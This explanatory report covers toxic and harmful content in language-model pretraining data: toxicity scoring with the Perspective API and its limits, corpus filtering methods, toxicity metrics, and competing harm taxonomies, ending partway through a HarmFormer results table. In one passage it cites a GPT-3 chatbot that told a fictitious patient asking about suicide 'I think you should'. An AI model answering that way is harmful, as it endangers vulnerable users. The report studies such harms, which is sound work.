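# Toxic and Harmful Content in Pretraining Data: Taxonomies of Harm, Effects on Model Output and the Costs of Filtering

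## Pretraining, toxicity scores and the ways text is filtered

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from public web pages, some of which contain racist abuse, pornography, quack medicine or bomb recipes. Since at least 2020, researchers have studied how much of this material ends up in training sets and whether it makes models produce more harmful text. They have also studied what else is lost when developers remove it, because the filtering tools are crude and delete a good deal of harmless text.

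### Learning to predict text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through the collection (the corpus), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. The quantity it tries to make small is the loss:

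L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. Each token adds more to the loss when the model gave it a lower probability as the next token. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

A pretrained model imitates its corpus because the loss measures only how well it predicts the text, not whether the text is true or decent. Suppose that in some corpus the words "people like you are" lead into an insult 30 times out of 100. A model that gives the insult a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.3, so training pushes the model towards producing the insult about as often as the corpus does. The match is only approximate, because real models generalise across millions of similar contexts and don't store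 a separate frequency for each phrase, but training always pushes towards the frequencies in the corpus.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with more questions, since web pages often contain lists of them. Developers usually train the model further. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) lists the later stages as fine-tuning on particular tasks, fine-tuning on many tasks at once, and learning from human feedback. Together these stages are called post-training, and the chatbots most people use have been through it. This difference affects how to interpret any experiment on toxic data, because a base model's output reflects the corpus fairly directly, whereas a post-trained model may have learned to avoid writing things it still could.

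### Where the text comes from

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many others start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web snapshots that has been running since 2007. According to Common Crawl, the November 2026 snapshot alone holds 2.2 billion pages.

Raw web crawl data makes poor training text, so dataset makers filter it. The makers of the seven open datasets in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) all followed roughly the same steps. They extracted the text from the HTML, applied simple rules (keep English, drop very short pages), deleted duplicates, and then used a trained classifier to pick out the better pages.

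Three corpora come up repeatedly in research on toxic data. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a cleaned version of a single 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, which Google built to train its T5 model. The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, combines one Common Crawl snapshot with books, research papers and other sources. FineWeb, the newest and by far the largest, was built by Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face and contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. Basic filters cut the crawl to 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates cut it to 20 trillion, and further rules cut it to the final 15 trillion. Removing toxic text is therefore one more cut in a process that already discards a great deal. A rule unrelated to harm can remove more text than any toxicity filter. When Penedo and colleagues tested C4's requirement that a line end in a punctuation mark, it removed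 around 30 percent of tokens.

### What a toxicity score is

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers who want to remove toxic text use software to identify it. For most of the past decade, the default choice among researchers has been the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It takes a comment and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

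Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw's Perspective API gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language, though most research uses only the main toxicity score. Because this definition is about manners rather than harm, a polite guide to making nerve gas would not count as toxic.

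The labels behind the scores came from crowd-workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Three to ten raters judged each comment, according to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation kept by ModsysML, a moderation-software project. The label is the share of raters who marked the comment as toxic, so six votes out of ten make a label of 0.6. For one public dataset, Jigsaw had 5,000 crowd-workers rate about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training set for the 2022 version was much bigger, at 38 million records, and heavily skewed towards English.

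Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented the demographics of these raters, so outsiders cannot work out why the classifier treats some groups' speech more harshly. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the raters were given a looser rule than the public definition, under which a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to drive people away. The instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone.

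According to Jigsaw, a toxicity score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten readers would call the comment toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Even reading a score of 0.7 as a seven-in-ten chance of toxicity is open to dispute. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, treated the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, meaning adjusted it so that scores match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw calibrated it on a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In a balanced set, a comment with a score of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of being toxic. When Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had raters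 label 10,000 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the raters labeled about 1.5 percent toxic. If toxic and harmless comments there get the same spread of scores as in the balanced set, a comment with a score of 0.7 has only about a 3 percent chance of being toxic, and one with 0.95 has about 22 percent. These figures are only an illustration, since many websites are more toxic than Wikipedia. In a small check, Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with the classifier 88 percent of the time, but overall agreement can be high even when a filter is wrong about many of the few items it flags.

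To classify text by its toxicity score, someone has to choose a threshold above which it counts as toxic. Jigsaw's documentation recommends 0.7 or 0.9 for studying harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering data, because low thresholds make bias more likely. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many papers use 0.7, often without giving a reason. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding, missing from Jigsaw's published documentation, that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text. This hardly matters for a comment, but the score for a long web page sent in one piece depends on its opening paragraph.

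As of early December 2026, the service is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will shut down after December 31, and Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets so that they remain available for comparison.

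### The same words in a different conversation

The invented sentence "Send them all back where they came from" is sensible advice about a refund when it appears under a post about a crate of mugs that arrived cracked, but it's abuse under a post about a refugee family who have just moved in down the road, and a moderator would be right to delete it there. The classifier gives it the same score in both places because its input is only those eight words. Jigsaw's interface had a field for the surrounding conversation, but according to the documentation, filling it in makes no difference to the score.

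Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two separate groups of raters label the same 250 random Wikipedia comments for toxicity. One group could also see the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments, or 5.2 percent. With context, nine of these changed to toxic and four changed to non-toxic.

The effect may be minor for moderating a forum, but for filtering a corpus the relevant number is the share of flagged comments that lose the label in context. Only 11 of the 250 comments had looked toxic without context, so the four that lost the label were more than a third of what a context-blind filter would have deleted. Eleven comments are too few to make the exact fraction reliable, but two later papers point in the same direction. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), 81 percent of the labels that changed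 when raters saw the earlier tweets went from toxic to non-toxic, though the researchers attributed some of the changes to rater error or to comments that were unclear either way. The data in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) also show context lowering perceived toxicity in most of the cases where it had any effect.

### Eight ways to filter a corpus

A toxicity classifier is only one way to filter harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models, chosen mostly from public leaderboards, and sorted the developers' methods for handling harmful text into eight families. Some of these weren't designed with harm in mind.

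Several filtering methods work by choosing where text comes from. The oldest is to use only *authoritative sources*. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with no further checks. *Document seeding* uses an outside signal to pick pages from the open web. For WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three, and it used an expanded version of the collection for GPT-3. Such a link suggests that somebody found the page worth sharing, which is some evidence of quality but weak evidence that the page is harmless.

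A *URL blacklist* excludes entire websites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the Falcon model's developers used one to build their corpus, RefinedWeb. They blocked 4.6 million domains and scored each remaining web address by the suspicious words in it, giving worse words more weight. Filtering by address takes little compute because it happens before the page itself is processed. However, blocking a whole site also removes any thoughtful articles on it.

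Other filters examine the text. A *rule-based* filter typically uses a list of banned words, and the best-known case is C4, the corpus for T5. Its developers discarded any page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". Because they deleted whole pages, one swear word in a quotation could remove a 5,000-word article.

A *quality-based* filter compares each page with a reference collection. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary web-crawl text, and dropped pages that differed too much from the reference text. This kind of filter can miss abuse, because the classifier learns only what the reference text looks like, and well-edited bigotry can resemble it.

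A *toxicity classifier* targets toxic text directly. The Allen Institute for AI used a small, fast one to filter Dolma, the corpus for its OLMo models. The classifier was trained on data that Jigsaw had released, so it reflects the judgments of Jigsaw's crowd-workers even though it doesn't use the Perspective API.

In *human-in-the-loop* filtering, people help build the dataset. The BLOOM project held hackathons where language researchers listed websites worth including, and its corpus, ROOTS, drew on that list. For its LaMDA model, Google had crowd-workers write prompts to help build a set of conversations labeled for harm. People can apply knowledge that no word list contains, but they work far too slowly to check a corpus of trillions of tokens page by page.

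The last family, *safety policy*, covers developers who state that they filtered according to their own policies but don't describe a method, as Google did for Gemini. Stranisci and Hardmeier also put Meta's Llama 3 in this group, because they understand Meta to have detected toxic text at this stage without removing it and to have used the information later.

Real pipelines combine several of these methods. The survey lists Google's Gemma under both rules and classifiers, and the FineWeb pipeline starts with a blocklist of adult websites.

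The survey also found that developers have become less open about filtering. Early reports such as BERT's did not address harmful content. Later, developers documented their filters and sometimes published the data in filtered and unfiltered versions, as with C4. More recent reports tend to be vague. Gemma's has only a couple of sentences about heuristics and classifiers, which is too little detail to reconstruct the filter. For ten models, including DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral and Grok-2, the survey found no mention of filtering for harm.

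Their explanation for the middle period is shakier. They credit the wave of openness to a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, but C4, their main example, came out before it. The count of ten is also a little unfair because it includes Alpaca and Zephyr, whose makers gave other groups' models extra post-training and so had no pretraining corpus to filter. And the survey stops at models from around the end of 2024. Still, the trend looks real. As a result, outside researchers mostly study filters that they can rebuild, such as C4's word list, and these may not be the ones the largest companies use. Stranisci and Hardmeier studied seven such filters and found that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men.

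### Measuring what a model writes

To tell whether filtering worked, researchers need to measure how toxic a model's own writing is. Gehman and colleagues introduced the two measures that became standard. For both, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a sentence (the prompt), has it write 25 continuations, and scores each with the Perspective API.

*Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. It measures how toxic the worst output tends to be. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher, the threshold for counting as toxic.

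A small invented case, with four prompts and four continuations each, shows the arithmetic:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.04, 0.11, 0.07, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20, 0.91, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.45 | 0.45 |

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of the last column, 0.57. Two of the four prompts have a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so toxicity probability is 0.5. Only three of the sixteen continuations are toxic, so the toxic fraction is 19 percent. This third measure is the main one in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks from Stanford.

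Both standard measures are based on the worst of many attempts, and readers often find them more alarming than they should. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.7 percent per attempt would produce a toxicity probability of 0.5 over 25 attempts. If the risk is concentrated in certain prompts, the overall rate has to be higher to produce the same result. With five attempts per prompt, the number HELM uses, the model with the uniform 2.7 percent chance would have a toxicity probability of about 0.13. Results from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same number of attempts.

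Developers often use the same classifier to filter the corpus and to grade the model. If they use the Perspective API for both, abuse that it misses stays in the corpus, the model learns to write it, and the API misses it again in the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such a test confirms errors it should expose. A low score after filtering is still evidence that the model writes less of what the classifier detects, but showing much more than that requires human raters or a different classifier.

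The classifier has also changed over the years, often without notice. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues took the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had scored in 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number above the 0.5 threshold fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. They also rescored the outputs of the 37 models in HELM, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on toxic fraction because the newer version of the classifier was more lenient. They recommended rescoring old outputs before comparing them with new ones, which will no longer be possible from January 2027.

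## How taxonomies of harm from language models are built

A model might pick up harmful material from the web that isn't toxic in Jigsaw's sense, such as confident but invented medical advice or somebody's leaked home address. To decide what to look for besides rude language, researchers and companies write harm taxonomies, which are organized lists of kinds of harm with a definition for each. Developers use them to label text, test models and write policies. The taxonomies differ a good deal, mostly because their makers started from different material and had different purposes.

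### DeepMind's six areas

One of the most cited taxonomies comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) renamed and rearranged some of them but still listed 21 risks in six areas.

DeepMind researchers from several disciplines began by holding workshops where they tried to foresee what could go wrong. They then looked for gaps by reading work in gender studies, philosophy, political science and computer science, along with civil society reports and the news. They finished the first version in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They did the work largely in-house and listed collaboration with outside partners and communities as future work.

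| Area (2022 names) | Where the harm comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Linking a religion with terrorism |
| Information hazards | The model gives out private or dangerous facts that it has read or can infer | Leaking a phone number |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives a high probability to false or poor statements | Stating a wrong dose |
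| Malicious uses | People set out to do harm with the model | Cheap disinformation |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users talk with the model and may trust it too much | Confiding private details |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Widespread use of models benefits some people more than others | Lost jobs |

The first three areas come from the training text, so filtering a corpus could help most directly with them. Filtering might also limit malicious use, since people can only misuse abilities the model has.

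Weidinger and colleagues also labeled each risk as "observed", if there was already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated", if there wasn't but it seemed likely enough to deserve attention. The 2022 version discusses observed risks in detail, with evidence and possible remedies, and only outlines the anticipated ones. Among malicious uses, it lists disinformation as observed and help with malicious code, scams and surveillance as anticipated. Anyone redoing the classification today would label help with malicious code as observed, and Weidinger and colleagues expected changes of this kind.

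However, a risk can count as "observed" if a model has produced a harmful output, even if nobody has been harmed. Part of their evidence that bad medical information causes material harm is a test in which a GPT-3 chatbot answered "I think you should" when doctors asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves.

### From training text to harm

The mechanisms behind the first three areas are quite different from one another, and deleting text works much better against some than others.

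Language models produce hate speech and stereotypes because they imitate their training text, which was written by people who live in unequal societies and are often abusive online. Groups that write little online face a further problem because most of the text about them comes from other people. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 percent of test cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5 percent. They add that models can exaggerate small biases in the data as well as copy them.

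Weidinger and colleagues describe a subtler harm, which they call exclusionary norms. If most pages that define a family describe a married man and woman with children, the model learns a definition that leaves out single parents. The way developers generate text can make this worse. If 60 percent of the definitions in a corpus take that form, a model that samples in proportion to its probabilities would give it about 60 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the likeliest next token could give it every time. Training also fixes the norms of the time when the corpus was written, so a model trained on old text may still treat a word as an insult after the people it once insulted have adopted it.

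Other harms come from a lack of text, because models work worse in languages and dialects with little training data. Even widely spoken languages can lack data. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet Weidinger and colleagues found that nobody had made a systematic effort to build labeled training sets for it. Deleting text cannot fix the shortage and may do damage. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measures against toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups.

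Private information leaks because models memorise some passages word for word. One team estimated that at least 0.1 percent of the samples it drew from GPT-2 were verbatim copies of training text, and some of them contained names and contact details. Filtering is an obvious remedy here, since a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't in its training data (although it might still infer other private facts).

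Misinformation is the hardest of these to filter out. False statements can be common, and they can look almost the same as true ones, as "birds cannot fly" does to "birds can fly". Weidinger and colleagues argue that training only on true sentences would not guarantee a truthful model, because truth often depends on who is speaking and when. They suggest this may be a theoretical limit, which is probably too strong, since they also report that larger models tend to do better on factual questions. But their argument is a good reason not to expect much from deleting false pages one by one.

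### Other ways to build a list

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) built the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* from 172 existing documents. They collected these by searching a database of computing research, following up citations and adding reports from nonprofits and professional bodies. Two researchers went through the documents and gave each new kind of harm a code. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing ("physical injury" became "physical harm") and grouped the remaining codes into themes.

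This taxonomy has five types of harm, all defined by what happens to people. Representational harms concern how a system depicts a group, and allocative harms concern what it withholds from that group, such as jobs or housing. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms include stalking, lost privacy and damage to health, and societal harms include damage to elections, culture and the environment. The taxonomy covers all kinds of algorithms, so much of it is not specific to text.

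This method finds the harms that researchers write about, which may not be the ones that hurt people most. It is also a little circular. Shelby and colleagues used "representational harm" and "allocative harm" as search terms because those ideas already dominated the field, so it is unsurprising that both became main categories. Those two categories are fairly precise, covering 14 and 11 of the original codes, while the interpersonal and societal categories are broad, covering 66 and 68.

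Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, adapted the 2022 DeepMind list using 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks. In a method called best-fit synthesis, they sorted a batch of these risks into DeepMind's categories, changed the categories to fit the ones left over, and repeated the process until the categories stopped changing. The risks that most often failed to fit were failures of the AI system itself, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak regulation among the people building and governing AI. The final list has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the team could place 87 percent of the risks in it. Most of the rest were too vague or weren't really risks.

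The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories added to the database that December. On average, a framework in the collection covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a developer who relies on any single one is probably overlooking many risks. The repository's first domain, "discrimination and toxicity", grew out of DeepMind's first area, so the resemblance between them does not confirm that DeepMind got it right. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the list they started from influences how they see the risks. They also had a single person code each risk, and they haven't tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

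The subdomain most relevant to filtering is "exposure to toxic content", which covers child sexual abuse material and extremism as well as profanity and inflammatory political speech. A filter that treated the whole subdomain as one class would give profanity the same label as child sexual abuse material.

### Lists for checking answers

Companies and benchmark makers need a narrower taxonomy that a person or a classifier can apply to one answer at a time. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, published an early version of its list with 13 hazards and tested models on seven of them. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* explains that this list focused on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions.

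The current MLCommons benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 categories. Five are physical hazards (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons) and five are nonphysical (hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and nonviolent crimes). The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, are contextual, and a developer can leave them out where they don't matter. For most of the crimes, an answer may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. According to MLCommons, the benchmark has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, and a system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1 percent of its answers break the rules.

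Meta's Llama Guard is a guardrail, a separate model that applies a similar list while a system is running and labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's description of Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA reproduces, lists 14 categories: the 12 from MLCommons, false information about elections, and the abuse of tools that run code.

Meta's and MLCommons's definitions differ on matters of policy. Meta includes prostitution among sex-related crimes, but MLCommons doesn't. Meta counts specialized medical advice as unsafe, while MLCommons accepts it if the answer tells the user to consult a professional. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that the categories for the first Llama Guard were part of the prompt, so a customer could replace them with others.

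### Harms to people and features of text

The distinction between representational and allocative harm is older than any of these lists. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, for example through stereotypes, insults or erasure. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly. Shelby and colleagues trace the idea of allocative harm in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and the DeepMind group took both terms from a 2020 paper by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues.

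One pattern in the data can cause both representational and allocative harm. Weidinger and colleagues describe Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from the company's past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Treating women as worse candidates is a representational harm, and denying them interviews as a result is an allocative harm. A language model can cause representational harm through its text alone, but it causes allocative harm only when somebody uses it to make decisions. Experiments that measure what a model writes therefore provide little evidence about allocative harm.

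It also helps to distinguish a feature of a text, such as containing a slur, from an effect on a person, such as humiliating a reader. A filter has access only to features. Shelby and colleagues define harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from using a system, so by their definition a document in a corpus hasn't harmed anyone yet. MLCommons accordingly prefers the word "hazard", meaning a possible source of harm. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combines features and effects, because "rude" describes a comment and "likely to make someone leave" predicts its effect.

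Both distinctions are difficult to apply in some cases. The word "queer", for example, was long a slur and is now a common self-description. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some reclaimed words are open to everybody, while others remain insulting unless a member of the group says them. The same sentence can therefore demean or affirm people depending on the speaker, whom a filter usually can't identify. Deleting the word everywhere would cause a different representational harm, erasure. Penalizing words with several meanings can also cost people money. Shelby and colleagues cite research on video platforms whose algorithms withheld advertising income over such words, which especially affected queer and trans creators and creators of color.

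Suppose a museum's website reprints the text of a Nazi poster to explain it. The page contains hateful words but informs its readers, and AILuminate's rules allow hateful material in educational answers. Weidinger and colleagues worry about a model that can't answer questions about the Holocaust but readily answers questions about the Cultural Revolution. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the poster's words, but as text that follows a historian's introduction. One scheme designed for web pages puts such material in its own class, "topical", so that a filter can keep it.

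A polite stereotype does harm without any of the features that toxicity filters look for. Sometimes the stereotype is visible in a single sentence. In cases that Weidinger and colleagues call distributional, each sentence is harmless by itself but the overall pattern is unfair, as when a model writes hundreds of fantasy stories and never makes the villain a woman. No single page of training data causes such a pattern, so there is nothing obvious to delete.

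An accurate recipe for a nerve agent fits neither the representational nor the allocative category of harm, because it doesn't insult a group or withhold anything from anyone. In DeepMind's scheme it could fall under information hazards or malicious uses, depending on whether one looks at the text or at the person using it. The closest category in Shelby and colleagues' scheme is probably "malinformation", true information that somebody shares in order to hurt people, but that fits badly if a chemist posted the recipe out of curiosity. AILuminate has a category for indiscriminate weapons, but whether the recipe breaks its rules depends on the level of detail. The rules permit common knowledge and forbid anything beyond it, including a plan assembled from public facts, so many pages that are each permissible could be combined into something hazardous.

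### One page under three taxonomies

In an invented parenting blog post, the writer says warmly that girls are naturally happiest looking after people and that a daughter who talks about engineering will usually grow out of it. For exam nerves, the writer suggests giving the child half of one of the parent's own sleeping tablets, but adds that this may not suit every child and that readers should check with their doctor. AILuminate's rules are for chatbot answers, so the comparison has to treat the post as if a model had written it.

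| Taxonomy | The remark about girls | The sleeping tablet | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Social stereotype | Poor medical information that could cause material harm | Harmful in two areas |
| Shelby and colleagues | Representational harm: stereotyping, and treating a social role as natural | Interpersonal harm to health, if a child takes it | Harmful once a system passes it on to people |
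| AILuminate | Probably not hate, which has to demean or dehumanize | Acceptable, because the post includes a disclaimer | No violation |

The page would probably be unsafe under Llama Guard's definitions, even though they come from nearly the same list as AILuminate's. The only reason would be its medical advice. Meta's definition makes no exception for disclaimers or accuracy, so a pharmacist's correct instructions could also be labeled unsafe. A toxicity classifier would most likely pass the page because the tone is friendly. A developer who wants to remove harmful pages from the corpus would therefore keep or delete this one depending on the list. Audits of real web text have also measured considerable disagreement between guardrails.

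### Objections and replies

The categories overlap. AI-written disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use in the AI Risk Repository, and Slattery and colleagues say that their domains are not mutually exclusive. This is fine for a checklist, because thinking of a risk twice is better than missing it. It is also not a problem for AILuminate, whose annotators judge only whether an answer breaks any rule, not which one. Overlap does matter when measuring how much of each kind of harm a corpus contains, because the totals depend on how coders classify content that fits more than one category. Slattery and colleagues' second scheme, which sorts risks by who causes them, whether they do so on purpose, and when, does have exclusive categories, but this left about a fifth of the risks under "other" on the question of who causes them.

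*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) makes a different complaint, that the big taxonomies, including Weidinger's and Shelby's, are too general to use. False information may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low one when they ask for a short story, so the paper argues that an assessment has to fit the application. This is sensible advice for someone launching a product, but much less useful to someone filtering a pretraining corpus, because the same base model may end up in both a tutoring program and a crime-writing tool, and nobody knows its uses when the filtering happens.

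The lists are also culturally narrow, as their makers mostly concede. Shelby and colleagues say that the literature they reviewed is largely Eurocentric, and Slattery and colleagues included only sources in English. Weidinger and colleagues give caste as an example of a hierarchy that outsiders may miss. Translating the tests doesn't solve this. Most multilingual safety tests still cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). MLCommons added French to AILuminate in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Classifiers are also weaker outside English. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of unsafe answers in English and 43 percent of those in seven other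 languages.

MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a more ambitious approach, in which people in each region decide what counts as an appropriate answer. Partners in countries including Singapore, India and South Korea have helped write more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. In one, a user asks whether to give a clock to a retiring Chinese colleague. The model should warn that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for seeing someone off at a funeral. Local partners should catch problems that a committee elsewhere would miss. But two countries may now grade the same answer differently, which loses some of the appeal of a single standard. MLCommons seems to accept this, and notes that people disagree about labels even when the definitions are very specific.

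Harms of omission are harder to correct. The lists made for checking answers cover what a text contains and have no entry for missing dialects or groups. MLCommons leaves bias out of AILuminate on the grounds that detecting it takes longer contexts or repeated interactions, which is a fair reason for a test built on single answers. The two broader taxonomies include omissions, one as "lower performance" and the other as "erasing social groups", but a filter that scores pages one at a time can't act on either. It can make both worse, and a count of the harmful text it removed won't include that damage.

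Finally, some categories can't be judged from the text alone. Meta concedes that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge that Llama Guard lacks. Defamation depends on whether a statement is false, and copyright infringement depends on who owns the text and what they have permitted. Privacy also depends on context, since a home address may be public for a shop owner but dangerous to reveal for someone hiding from a violent partner. Meta suggests using more complex systems where these categories matter, which is feasible for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time. Checking trillions of tokens that way would be much harder, and none of the eight families of filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey looks up whether a page is true.

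## Sorting web pages into safe, topical and toxic

A developer filtering a corpus needs a taxonomy that leads to a decision about each page. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft wrote one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), turned it into a filter, and used it to estimate how much harmful text three well-known corpora contain.

### Five harms and three labels

The taxonomy has five categories of harm, and a page gets one of three labels for each category. A *safe* page has nothing to do with the harm. A *topical* page discusses it without promoting it, as news, medical advice and history do. A *toxic* page promotes the harm or helps people do it. The examples below are modelled on those of Mendu and colleagues.

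| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | Promotion of racial hatred |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people think the Earth is flat | Health disinformation |
| Sexual content | A page on how pornography affects relationships | Pornography |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web |
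| Self-inflicted harm | Resources for preventing suicide | Posts that romanticize suicide |

Unlike in Jigsaw's definition, "toxic" here is about harm rather than manners, so a film review full of swearing is probably safe.

The topical label lets a developer delete a neo-Nazi site that reprints a poster while keeping a museum's page that explains it. But the filter then has to infer a page's purpose from its text, and most of its mistakes come from this step.

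### Two experts, a prompt and a small classifier

To build the filter, Mendu and colleagues had two in-house experts label a few hundred pages, then used these to test a prompt for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. GPT-4o labeled 3 million pages with that prompt, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on those labels.

To find pages for the experts, the researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and had GPT-4o pick out everything with even a remote connection to one of the harms. That left about 50,000. They sampled these across all the topics and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. The experts labeled each page independently, and their agreement on a standard measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77:

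α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.77, the experts disagreed a little less than a quarter as much as they would have by chance. That is good for such a subjective task, but even specialists differed over a fair number of pages.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o chose most of the pages on which the experts later tested it. Harmful pages that GPT-4o doesn't recognize will rarely reach the experts, so the test leaves out most such misses. This may have happened, because the broad prompt, which was supposed to catch everything, kept about 5 percent of its million pages, while the final prompt labeled about 7.5 percent of Common Crawl pages toxic or topical, assuming that few pages count as both. Either the broad prompt missed many pages or the final one flags too many.

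Researchers usually describe a classifier's accuracy with precision, the share of flagged pages that really are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags. A combined score, F1, is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The final prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 against the experts' labels. The Perspective API had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages, many of which are politely worded.

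The prompt also works much worse with other models. Its F1 was 0.83 with GPT-4o, 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Google's smaller Gemma 2. Mendu and colleagues tuned the wording for GPT-4o, so anyone who moves to a newer model should tune and test it again.

Running GPT-4o on trillions of tokens would be very expensive, so the researchers trained HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. They built it from Longformer, an existing model for long documents, using about 258,000 of the pages that GPT-4o had labeled. HarmFormer classifies each page separately for each of the five harms. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, so it can miss a harmful passage far down a long page.

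| Toxic pages in | GPT-4o prompt: F1 against the experts | HarmFormer: F1 against the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.88 | 0.91 |
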